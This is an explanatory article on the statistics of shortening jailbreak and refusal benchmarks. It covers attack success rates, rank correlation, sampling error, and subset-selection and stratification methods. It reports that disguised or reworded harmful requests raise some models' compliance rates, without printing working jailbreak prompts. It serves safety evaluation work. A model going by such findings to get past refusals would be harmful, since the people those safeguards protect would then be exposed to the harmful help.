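# How few jailbreak prompts are enough to rank language models by refusal robustness

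## What does it mean to rank models by how well they refuse, and why use fewer prompts?

Developers train most chat models to decline requests for harmful help, such as instructions for fraud or for building a weapon. Refusal robustness is how consistently a model declines them. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around that training, usually by disguising a harmful request. To compare models, researchers send each one the same set of harmful prompts, called a safety benchmark, and count how often it complies. These benchmarks range from a hundred prompts to more than ten thousand. Since running a full benchmark on many models is slow and can be expensive, several groups have asked whether a few hundred prompts, or a few dozen, would produce the same ranking.

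### From a prompt to an attack success rate

A tester sends a prompt to the model and passes the response to a judge, which decides whether the model complied with the harmful request. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for refusal phrases, or another language model. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines the judge as a function of the response and the harmful goal in plain words, so the judge checks the response against the plain goal even when the prompt disguises it.

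Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, arrange the outcomes in a response matrix. Each row is a model, each column is a prompt (an "item", in the vocabulary of testing), and each cell holds 1 for a safe response or 0 for an unsafe one. Here is an invented matrix with four models and five items:

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | ASR |
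|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

The last column is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests with which the model complied. If $x_{mj}$ is the cell for model $m$ and item $j$, and there are $N$ items, then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_m = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_{mj}.$$

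Ranking models by refusal robustness means sorting them by this number, lowest first. All four models gave the same outcome on items 1 and 5, so a tester could drop both and still rank A above B, B above C and C above D. In real matrices, unlike this one, a model that is safer overall will fail some prompts that a weaker model refuses. But real matrices also contain many columns like items 1 and 5, which is the main reason to think a benchmark can shrink.

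The 1 or 0 in a cell depends partly on how the test is scored and run. Some judges give graded scores, which need a cut-off before they can go into a yes-or-no table. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) scores each response 0, 0.5 or 1 and counts only the 1s as refusals, while *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a scale from 0 to 1 based on how specific and convincing the harmful answer is. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ASR also depends on which judge the tester uses, how many attempts an attack gets at each request and how the model is configured.

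### Plain requests and disguised ones

A test prompt can state a harmful request openly or put it inside a jailbreak. The open version is called a seed prompt, and a tester can turn it into one jailbreak version per attack technique.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tried both kinds on eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. MLCommons is a non-profit association that runs AI benchmarks. The team chose 264 seeds, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. Its automated judge marked 11.08% of the responses to plain seeds as unsafe, and 18.65% after eleven attacks had transformed the seeds. Unsafe rates rose by about 21 percentage points on average for the three smaller models, but three of the five large ones had lower unsafe rates under attack than on the plain seeds. Maple and colleagues cannot yet say why. The large models may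 have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or the judge may have misclassified the responses.

Two models can swap places in a refusal ranking when the same requests are reworded. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *SORRY-Bench* that OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 30% of plain harmful requests, while Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, complied with 67%. When they reworded the requests as logical appeals, GPT-4o complied with 90% and Mistral-7B-Instruct with 80%.

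Most of the studies that shortened safety benchmarks used material that had not been turned into jailbreaks. Spagliardi and colleagues used six benchmarks, including sets of direct requests and two sets of multiple-choice questions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 models on eight benchmarks. Five of those cover refusal of harmful requests, mostly plain ones, and the others cover truthfulness, health questions and wrongly refusing harmless requests. A subset that works on such material may also work on jailbreaks, but that needs separate evidence.

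### How large the benchmarks are, and what a full run costs

AdvBench is the oldest of the widely used sets. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which describes 500 harmful behaviours, though later users count 520 prompts. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues introduced HarmBench in *HarmBench* (2024) and used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. The largest set in the table below is AILuminate, a general safety benchmark that Ghosh, Luger and colleagues built for MLCommons and describe in *AILuminate* (2025). The 264 jailbreak seeds came from this benchmark.

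| Benchmark | Harmful prompts | Composition | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | ten categories of misuse, plus 100 matching harmless requests | Chao and colleagues |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | six categories, at least 50 prompts in each | Souly and colleagues |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 44 categories with ten prompts each, plus 8,800 reworded versions | Xie and colleagues |
| HarmBench | 510 | 400 text prompts and 110 with images | Mazeika and colleagues |
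| AdvBench | 520 | plain instructions | Souly and colleagues |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 314 categories from laws and company policies, some prompts mildly reworded | Zeng and colleagues |
| AILuminate | 12,000 | twelve kinds of harm, plus 12,000 practice prompts | Ghosh and colleagues |

One run is quick and inexpensive when the prompt set is small and the judge is automated. Souly and colleagues could run a dozen jailbreaks over all 313 of their prompts, and judge the responses, in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. Xie and colleagues reported that one judging pass over their 440 prompts took up to 20 minutes and $3 with GPT-4o, or about ten seconds with a small model they had trained to judge responses. These figures alone would give little reason to use fewer prompts.

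Each model has to answer every prompt, so the number of responses is the number of models multiplied by the number of prompts. The AIR-Bench matrix that Spagliardi and colleagues analysed has 82 models and 5,694 items, or about 467,000 responses for one benchmark. Jailbreaks increase the number of prompts, since putting 264 seeds through eleven attacks each would produce 2,904 prompts per model. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models on the 440 plain requests but only eight on the reworded versions, because they lacked the computing power to test more. Testing every checkpoint during training, and not just the finished model, multiplies the total again.

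Human review costs far more than machine judging. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 labelling 1,361 responses, or about $1.84 each, using the median of five people's ratings as the final label. At that rate, labelling one model's responses to the 12,000 official AILuminate prompts would cost roughly $22,000. In practice, people check only samples. Ghosh and colleagues had three raters label each response in their sample. Maple and colleagues labelled 859 responses, with nine reviewers going over the first 40 and a single reviewer labelling the rest. A 200-prompt test would cost under $400 per model at Souly and colleagues' rate, cheap enough for several people to read every response. A shorter test can therefore be judged more reliably than a longer one that depends on an unreliable judge.

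### Four things a tester might want

The number of prompts needed depends on what the tester wants to know, and people often use "ranking models" to describe four different aims.

The easiest ranking task is to put a varied group of models in rough order. Zeng and colleagues found refusal rates from 15% to 89% among 22 models, and almost any sensible sample of prompts will put the models at the two ends of that range in the right order.

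Telling apart two models with similar compliance rates is much harder. On SORRY-Bench, 27 of the 56 models had compliance rates between 20% and 50%. If those 27 were evenly spaced, adjacent models would differ by a little over one percentage point, or about five prompts out of 440. On a subset of 44 prompts, the expected difference would be about half a prompt.

A tester may instead need the ASR itself. An accurate ranking is then not enough, because a subset of unusually hard prompts can preserve the ranking while overstating every model's ASR. For example, the grades MLCommons gives AI systems depend on their actual rates of unsafe responses, and "Good" requires a rate between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference system.

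The most demanding aim is to show that a model's ASR is below some low limit. Ghosh and colleagues set the top AILuminate grade, "Excellent", at no more than 0.1% unsafe responses, or 12 out of 12,000. On 300 randomly drawn prompts, a model exactly at the limit would produce 0.3 unsafe responses on average. It would usually produce none, and so would many models over the limit. Finding no unsafe responses on 300 prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model deserves the grade, even if the same prompts rank a varied group of models very well.

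### Measuring how well a subset does

Two of the usual measures compare ASRs. Let $a_m$ be the ASR of model $m$ on the full set, $\hat a_m$ the estimate from the subset, and $M$ the number of models. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the misses before averaging, so that large ones weigh more:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}|\hat a_m - a_m|, \qquad \mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\hat a_m - a_m)^2}.$$

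Rank correlation compares only the orders. With $d_m$ for the difference between a model's rank on the full set and its rank on the subset, and no ties, Spearman's rho is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{M(M^2-1)}.$$

It equals 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

If the tester keeps only items 2, 3 and 4 from the small matrix above, the ASRs of models A to D become 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. The order is still perfect, so rho is 1, but the ASRs are off by 13 percentage points on average, with an RMSE of 15 points. The subset is therefore good for ranking these models but poor for estimating their ASRs.

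Rho's own weakness is that it can be high even when the top models are in the wrong order. For example, ten models might be numbered from safest to least safe on the full set, and a subset might swap 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on down to 9 with 10. No model is then in its right place, but each rank is off by only one, so the squared differences add up to 10 and rho is 1 − 60/990, or 0.94. If another subset drops the safest model to fourth place and moves the next three up by one, the squared differences add up to 12 and rho is 0.93.

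This is close to how researchers have scored short safety tests. Spagliardi and colleagues call rho "Agreement", compute it on ten held-out models at a time (models that played no part in choosing the items), average it over 70 to 100 random splits, and treat 0.90 as the target. Their "90% Agreement" is therefore an average rho of 0.90, not the share of models or pairs of models in the right order, and it does not establish which model is first. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also report rho, but their main criterion is the RMSE of the scores. A rho of 0.90 may be enough to weed out the worst of a varied group, but it is not enough to name a winner.

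### Reliable compared with what?

All of these measures, like nearly every study of shortened benchmarks, treat the full set's results as the truth. A subset is "reliable" in this sense if it gives the same answer as the full set. The word can also mean that the answer holds for the wider population of harmful requests and attacks, of which the full set is only a sample. Ghosh and colleagues list sampling error as a limit on their own grades, because their prompts come from an unlimited space of possible wordings and another sample might favour different models.

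The full prompt sets are not random samples of all possible harmful requests. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520 prompts, so a subset that represents AdvBench will also over-represent bombs. Maple and colleagues screened their seed prompts on twelve models, kept those that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two, and then favoured the ones that most of the models had handled safely. That is a sensible way to find prompts on which a jailbreak can make a difference, but the resulting attack success rate (ASR) describes the chosen seeds, not harmful requests in general. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety? (2026)* makes a related criticism of AIR-Bench 2024, which uses static, single-turn prompts and doesn't explain how its results translate into risk once a model is in use.

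Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that a reduced test that reproduces a benchmark's results does not thereby predict how safe a model will be in deployment. Even a tester who sends all 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts, and so reproduces the benchmark exactly, can still misjudge safety in deployment, and no choice of subset can remove that error.

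## How much can a random subset of prompts tell?

The simplest way to shorten the test is to pick prompts at random from the full set. A tester sends the same prompts to every model and uses each model's ASR on them to estimate its ASR on the full set. Sampling theory gives the likely size of the error, so the tester can work out beforehand roughly how many prompts a comparison needs.

### The margin of error on one ASR

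Suppose a model complies with a share $a$ of the $N$ prompts in the full set. Score each compliance as 1 and each refusal as 0. A prompt picked at random then scores 1 with probability $a$, so its expected score is $a$ and its variance is

$$a(1-a)^2 + (1-a)a^2 = a(1-a).$$

Averaging $k$ independent picks divides the variance by $k$. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate $\hat a$ and the true $a$:

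$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat a) = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{k}}.$$

In large samples, the estimates follow a normal distribution, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. With 300 prompts and a true ASR of 10%, the standard error is 1.73 percentage points and the 95% margin is 3.4 points, so about 95% of draws would give an ASR between 6.6% and 13.4%. With 30 prompts, the margin is nearly 11 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts because $k$ is under a square root.

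This formula slightly overstates the error when the draw takes up a good part of the benchmark. A tester never picks the same prompt twice, so the uncertainty shrinks as the draw grows and disappears when $k = N$. The finite-population correction allows for this by multiplying the standard error by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{N-1}}.$$

The margin drops only from 3.4 to 3.3 points for 300 of AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts, but to 1.9 points for 300 of SORRY-Bench's 440.

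The correction is appropriate only if the tester wants to know the ASR on that particular benchmark. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from an unlimited population of possible questions, so no correction applies. Under that assumption, an ASR of 10% measured on all 440 SORRY-Bench prompts still has a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points.

### Two models on the same prompts

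A ranking depends on differences between models. Write $v = a(1-a)$ for the variance of one model's outcome on a random prompt, and $r$ for the correlation between two models' outcomes across prompts. If models A and B answer the same $k$ prompts, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a_B - \hat a_A) = \frac{v_A + v_B - 2r\sqrt{v_A v_B}}{k}.$$

The last term is zero when each model gets a separate random sample of prompts. When models share prompts, the term is usually positive because they tend to fail on some of the same requests, and this makes the estimated difference between them more precise. Miller calls this a free reduction in variance and recommends computing it wherever item-by-item results are available.

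If models A and B have true ASRs of 10% and 15%, and each is tested on a separate sample of 300 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 2.7 points. The 5-point gap is 1.86 standard errors, so B has about a 3% chance of looking safer than A. If both models answer the same prompts and we assume their outcomes correlate at 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and the chance of the wrong order falls to about 0.5%. At a correlation of 0.3, that chance would be a little over 1%. A tester with a response matrix can calculate the actual correlation.

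The gain comes from prompts on which both models behave the same way, because these don't affect the difference between them. With a correlation of 0.5, both models would refuse about 246 of the 300 prompts and both would comply with about 21. The order depends on the remaining 34 or so, which include about 24 on which only B complies and about nine on which only A does.

The table gives the chance of the wrong order for other subset sizes, based on the normal approximation. Ties are split evenly, and the full set is assumed to be much larger than the subset.

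| Prompts | 10% v. 15%, separate samples | 10% v. 15%, shared prompts | 1% v. 2%, separate samples | 1% v. 2%, shared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28% | 20% | 37% | 33% |
| 100 | 14% | 7% | 28% | 21% |
| 300 | 3% | 0.5% | 16% | 8% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3% | 0.6% |

Getting the order right is easier than showing that it is right. A tester sees only one draw and has to judge from it whether the gap could be luck. Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a true difference $\delta$ with a given probability. For a conventional 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detection, it is

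$$k = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{v_A + v_B - 2r\sqrt{v_A v_B}}{\delta^2}.$$

By this calculation, telling a 10% rate from a 15% rate takes about 350 prompts if both models get the same ones, or 680 per model if each gets a separate sample. Miller's example, a three-point difference on a test with fractional scores, needs 969 questions.

Ranking closely matched models takes far more prompts. If two models on SORRY-Bench have compliance rates near 35% and differ by 1.15 points, about the average gap in that crowded part of the ranking, a random 44 of the 440 prompts would put them in the wrong order about 43% of the time, again assuming a correlation of 0.5. Getting that below 5% would take about 400 prompts.

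### When the models rarely comply

Low ASRs have small standard errors, but the gaps between models are small too. With true ASRs of 1% and 2% and separate samples of 300 prompts, the expected counts of unsafe responses are three and six. The worse model scores better about 12% of the time, and the two tie about 8% of the time. Testing both models on the same 300 prompts helps, but the expected number of prompts on which they differ is then below five, so one mistake by the judge could matter.

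The normal approximation also fails when a model refuses every prompt. If it refuses all 300, the estimated ASR and its estimated standard error are both 0, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that there is no uncertainty about the model's safety. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to the approximation partly for this reason in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation for large samples.) They simulated tests of 3 to 100 items with known success rates. Even at 100 items, the nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

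That figure averages over success rates from 0 to 100%, and the problem is worse near the ends. With a true ASR of 1% and 300 prompts, a direct calculation shows that the normal interval contains the true ASR only about 80% of the time. Bootstrapping, which estimates the error by resampling the observed responses, does not help. If all 300 responses are refusals, every resample is too, and the estimated error is zero.

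Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, which for $z = 1.96$ runs between

$$\frac{\hat a + \dfrac{z^2}{2k} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{k} + \dfrac{z^2}{4k^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{k}}.$$

The interval contains every true ASR that would make the observed count unsurprising, with the standard error calculated from each candidate ASR rather than the observed one. Its coverage in the 1% example is about 97%.

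| Unsafe responses out of 300 | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% |
| 3 | −0.1% to 2.1% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| 30 | 6.6% to 13.4% | 7.1% to 13.9% |

The other replacement is a Bayesian interval. The tester first treats every ASR from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $S$ unsafe responses to $k$ prompts, the updated belief is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+k-S$, and the interval is its middle 95%. To compare two models on the same prompts, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model of the paired results, because the other methods they tried gave poor coverage in small samples. It also gives the probability that one model is safer than the other, which is needed to rank them.

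Miller accepts the normal approximation when there are many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands but don't name an exact cut-off. For refusal tests, the number of unsafe responses is a better guide to whether it works than the number of prompts. In the table above, the choice of interval hardly matters at 30 unsafe responses but matters a good deal at three.

A model with ASR $a$ refuses 300 random prompts in a row with probability $(1-a)^{300}$. That probability falls to 5% at $a = 0.99\%$, so zero failures in 300 prompts rules out only ASRs above about 1% at 95% confidence. The Wilson limit of 1.3% is higher because a two-sided interval allows for error in both directions. To support the 0.1% limit for AILuminate's top grade, a tester would need about 3,000 random prompts with no unsafe responses, or about 2,500 if the claim covers only the 12,000 official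 prompts.

### Several versions of one request

All these figures assume that the tester draws prompts one at a time. A tester might instead pick 27 MLCommons seeds and use all eleven versions of each, which gives 297 of the 2,904 combinations of seeds and attacks. But a model that refuses one version of a request may well refuse the others, so these prompts carry less information than 297 unrelated ones.

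Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which multiplies the variance. With $m$ versions per seed and a correlation $r_s$ between outcomes on versions of the same seed, it is

$$1 + (m-1)\,r_s.$$

If $r_s$ were 0.3, the variance would be four times as large, and the 297 prompts would be worth about 74 independent ones.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this loss on two general benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic uses templates to generate many variants of school maths problems. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.65 points. When he drew ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.24 points, and nominal 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only 51% of the time. Grouping mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from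 12 code repositories. The score had a standard deviation of 9.0 points with forty tasks from two repositories, compared with 7.1 points with forty tasks drawn at random.

Versions of one harmful request under eleven different attacks probably have less in common than versions of one maths problem with different numbers, but a tester would have to measure how much less. It is safer to draw at random from all 2,904 combinations of request and attack. A random 300 would include about 184 different seeds, and the ordinary standard error would then hold for the full-set ASR. A tester could also spread the sample by drawing fixed numbers from each type of harm or attack.

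### Errors that all the models share

A short test usually covers more than two models, and the random choice of prompts affects all their results at once. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) work out how this affects the average error. They state their results for scores, but the same results hold for ASRs.

Let $E_m = \hat a_m - a_m$ be the error for model $m$. The common shift is the average error over all $M$ models:

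$$\bar E = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} E_m.$$

The average error in ASR is positive when the subset happens to contain prompts that draw unsafe responses more often than the full set does. Suppose the tester drops item 1, which every model passed, from the previous section's matrix of four models and five items. The ASRs of A to D rise from 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. All four are too high, by 12.5 points on average, but the order is still correct.

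To see how large the shift tends to be, Ling and colleagues make two simplifications. Every model's outcomes have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of models has the same correlation $r$. The standard deviation of the common shift is then

$$s = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}\;\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{M}}.$$

The first square root contains the sample size and the finite-population correction. The second shows how far the errors of different models cancel. Models often share training data, designs and methods, and some learn from the outputs of others, so they tend to fail on the same prompts. This makes $r$ positive, so as $M$ grows, the term $(1-r)/M$ approaches 0 but $r$ remains. If the models failed on unrelated prompts, $r$ would be 0 and the shift would keep shrinking toward 0 as the tester added models.

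If we draw 300 prompts at random from a very large set, with every ASR near 10% and a correlation of 0.5 between models, one model's standard error is 1.73 points. The common shift has a standard deviation of 1.28 points with ten models and 1.23 with a hundred, and it stays above 1.22 however many models we test. With a hundred uncorrelated models, it would be 0.17. Testing more models therefore does little to make up for an unlucky choice of prompts.

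The same correlation explains why random draws usually do well but occasionally do very badly. In this simplified model the MAE, averaged over many draws, is about 1.38 points whatever the correlation. If the models are uncorrelated, nearly every draw comes out close to that figure, because some errors are large and others small. If they are correlated, a draw tends to be good for most of the models or bad for most of them. Ling and colleagues prove that, with many models, the most common MAE then lies near

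$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}\;\sqrt{1-r},$$

which is 0.98 points in the example. A minority of bad draws brings the average back up to 1.38. The MAE can never be smaller than the absolute value of the common shift, so at least 4% of draws would miss by more than 2.5 points on average. A hundred uncorrelated models would almost never have so large an average miss.

For rankings, correlation is a help. Under the same simplifications, the variance of the error in the difference between two models is

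$$\mathrm{Var}(E_A - E_B) = 2\sigma^2\,\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}\,(1-r).$$

When both models get the same prompts, any error that shifts their ASRs equally cancels in the difference between them. As $r$ rises, more of the error is shared and the error in the difference shrinks, so a subset can estimate every ASR badly and still rank the models well.

The shift cancels only partly, because a hard subset does not change every model's ASR by the same amount. In the small matrix, the errors ranged from 5 points for model A to 20 for model D. A model with an ASR of 1% can fall by at most one point, however easy the subset. The equal-variance assumption also fits poorly when a group includes both very safe and very unsafe models. The shift cancels only if both models answered the same prompts, so comparing a new model's ASR on a subset with an older model's published ASR on the full set leaves the whole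 error in place.

### Choosing the best-balanced of many random draws

Ling and colleagues' remedy, which they call BestRand, is to draw many random subsets and keep one that looks typical. A few models, the probes, answer a pool of prompts beforehand, and their results show which subsets are unusually easy or hard. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random pool of prompts, by default four times as large as the final subset, and run five probe models on it.
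2. Calculate each probe's average score over the whole pool.
3. Draw 128 random subsets of the final size from the pool. For each one, calculate the five probes' averages and add up their squared distances from the pool averages.
4. Keep the subset with the smallest total, and run all the other models on that subset alone.

For a 300-prompt subset of AIR-Bench, the pool would have 1,200 prompts and the probes would produce 6,000 responses, slightly more than the 5,694 from running one model on the full benchmark. Step 3 reuses those responses, so trying 128 subsets takes almost no extra compute.

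How much this removes depends on how well the probes track prompt difficulty for models in general. If their results explain a share $R^2$ of the variance in difficulty, perfect matching would shrink the standard deviation of the common shift from $s$ to $s\sqrt{1-R^2}$. An $R^2$ of 0.75 would halve it. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because no subset matches perfectly and the pool is itself a sample of the full set.

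A probe that refuses every prompt is useless here because its average is the same on every subset. Ling and colleagues found that the choice of probes made little difference on general benchmarks, except that probes taken only from low-scoring models did worse than probes spread over the whole range. A safety tester also has reason to avoid using only the safest models as probes.

### Results on 70 benchmarks

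Ling and colleagues tested random draws and BestRand on 44 text benchmarks, 16 image-and-text benchmarks, and 10 agent benchmarks. They used five models as probes and measured the errors on other models. The table shows the MAE in percentage points, averaged over 10,000 runs per benchmark and then over the benchmarks in each group.

| Share of items kept | Text, random | Text, BestRand | Images, random | Images, BestRand | Agents, random | Agents, BestRand |
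|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.37 | 6.27 | 6.89 | 6.16 | 13.32 | 11.94 |
| 5% | 4.60 | 3.92 | 4.30 | 3.83 | 8.22 | 7.30 |
| 10% | 3.17 | 2.67 | 2.94 | 2.61 | 5.48 | 4.82 |
| 15% | 2.51 | 2.09 | 2.34 | 2.06 | 4.38 | 3.82 |
| 20% | 2.11 | 1.73 | 1.96 | 1.71 | 3.65 | 3.14 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.82 | 1.56 |

The number of items sampled matters more than the percentage, and the same percentage can give very different numbers of items. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions, 2% is 281 questions, and a random sample of that size had an MAE of 2.27 points. On Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark with 89 tasks, 2% is about two tasks. Several agent benchmarks are this small, which helps explain why that group has the largest errors.

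BestRand lowered the average error by roughly 10 to 20% compared with a plain random draw. To match a 15% reduction at 300 AIR-Bench prompts, a random draw would need about 105 more prompts per model. Because BestRand requires 6,000 probe responses, it would reduce the total number of responses collected only after about 55 models. A tester who already has responses from older models would not need to collect the probe responses.

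The stronger case for BestRand is that it avoids bad draws. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, keeping 20% of the items gave an MAE of 2.35 points with random draws and 1.64 with BestRand. The MAE also varied less between draws, with its standard deviation falling from 1.01 points to 0.42. The benefit was smaller on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where BestRand reduced the MAE only from 3.12 to 3.00 points at the same share.

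BestRand ranked the models about as well as random draws did. On the text benchmarks, the average rank correlation with 10% of the items was 0.903 for random draws and 0.904 for BestRand. With 20%, it was 0.941 and 0.942. On the agent benchmarks, both methods reached 0.905 with 20%. This fits the theory, since BestRand mainly removes an error that shifts the models' scores in the same direction. The averages include some poor results. On GPQA, random draws of 20%, or about 109 questions, had a rank correlation of only 0.72.

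None of the 70 is a general refusal or jailbreak benchmark. The closest is CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity suite that partly tests whether models comply with malicious requests and resist prompt injection (instructions planted in the material a model is given). Ling and colleagues had only five test models for it. The sampling formulas apply to any response matrix, but the size of the common shift depends on how strongly models' refusals correlate. One cybersecurity suite with five models is little evidence about that correlation. The theory also excludes models whose outcome is the same on every item. On an easy set of plain harmful requests, this could exclude the safest models, which are often the ones a tester most wants to tell apart.

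## Does it help to sample by type of harm and type of attack?

A random draw of 300 prompts may by chance contain too many requests about fraud or too few role-play attacks, which shifts the estimated ASR. Many safety benchmarks label each prompt by type of harm, and a jailbreak benchmark can also label it by type of attack. In stratified sampling, a tester uses these labels to divide the full set into groups (strata) and draws a set number of prompts at random from each. This makes the estimate more precise when ASRs differ a lot between groups.

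### Weights and allocations

Suppose stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ of the $N$ prompts in the full set. The tester draws $k_h$ prompts from it and finds an ASR of $\hat a_h$ on them. The estimate for the full set weights each stratum by its size:

$$\hat a = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat a_h.$$

The weights matter whenever the sample has a different mix of prompts from the full set. Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts are plain and half are disguised. Model A complies with 2% of the plain prompts and 40% of the disguised ones, so its ASR is 21%. Model B complies with 20% and 26%, so its ASR is 23%. If a tester draws 67 plain prompts and 233 disguised ones and takes an unweighted average, the expected results are 31.5% for A and 24.7% for B, which reverses their order. The weighted estimate is correct on average for both models.

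Write $v_h = a_h(1-a_h)$ for the variance of outcomes within stratum $h$. If the strata are large compared with the samples, the variance of the weighted estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a) = \sum_h \left(\frac{N_h}{N}\right)^2 \frac{v_h}{k_h}.$$

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the full set. To see what this gains, split the variance of a simple random draw into two parts:

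$$a(1-a) = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N} v_h + \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}(a_h - a)^2.$$

The last sum comes from differences between strata, and proportional allocation removes it. For model A it is 0.036 out of 0.166, or 22%.

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, puts more prompts where outcomes vary more:

$$k_h = k\,\frac{N_h\sqrt{v_h}}{\sum_j N_j\sqrt{v_j}}.$$

Outcomes vary most at an ASR of 50% and not at all at 0% or 100%. Model A's standard deviations are 0.14 on plain prompts and 0.49 on disguised ones, which gives the 67 and 233 above.

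| Design, 300 prompts | Plain | Disguised | Standard error, model A | Random prompts needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 150 | about 150 | 2.35 points | 300 |
| Proportional | 150 | 150 | 2.08 points | 383 |
| Neyman | 67 | 233 | 1.82 points | 502 |

### One allocation for many models

The best allocation depends on the model's ASRs, so it differs between models. If model C complies with 5% of the plain prompts and 10% of the disguised ones, its best allocation is 126 plain prompts and 174 disguised ones. With the allocation chosen for model A, C's standard error is 1.66 points, which is larger than the 1.52 points from a simple random draw without strata.

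If each model had its own allocation, the models would get different prompts, and the tester would lose much of the advantage of paired comparisons. One compromise is to replace $v_h$ in Neyman's formula with its average over the models, which minimises the average variance of their estimates. A tester who cares mainly about two closely matched models can instead replace $v_h$ with the variance of the difference between their outcomes. A stratum where both models refuse nearly everything then gets few prompts.

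For Neyman allocation, the tester has to estimate the variance within each stratum from earlier models or a pilot. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) show in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* that with large strata, proportional allocation is never less precise than a simple random draw, but Neyman allocation can be less precise if the variance estimates are wrong. They tested both methods on image classifiers. On one dataset, Neyman allocation gave too few labels to the images the classifier was most confident about, even though the classifier's results on those images still varied considerably.

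The equivalent mistake in a refusal test is to assume that every model will refuse all the prompts in some group. If the true ASR in that group is 2%, a pilot of ten prompts will find no unsafe response 82% of the time. The estimated variance is then zero, and Neyman's formula assigns the group no further prompts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) avoids this by adding half a count to both the safe and unsafe totals before computing the variance, so zero unsafe responses in ten prompts gives an estimated ASR of 4.5%. An estimate from ten prompts is still rough, though, and *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result by Cai and Rafi that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less precise than a balanced one. Proportional allocation is therefore the safer default for a ranking.

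### How much precision the labels add

The jailbreak benchmark that Maple and colleagues built for MLCommons gives some idea of how much ASRs differ between types of harm. The table shows, for each type, the share of responses to its 24 seeds that were unsafe, averaged over the eight systems.

| Type of harm | Plain seeds | Under attack | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
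| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | +9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | +11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | +8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | +8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | +1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | +2.89 |
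| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All | 11.08% | 18.65% | +7.57 |

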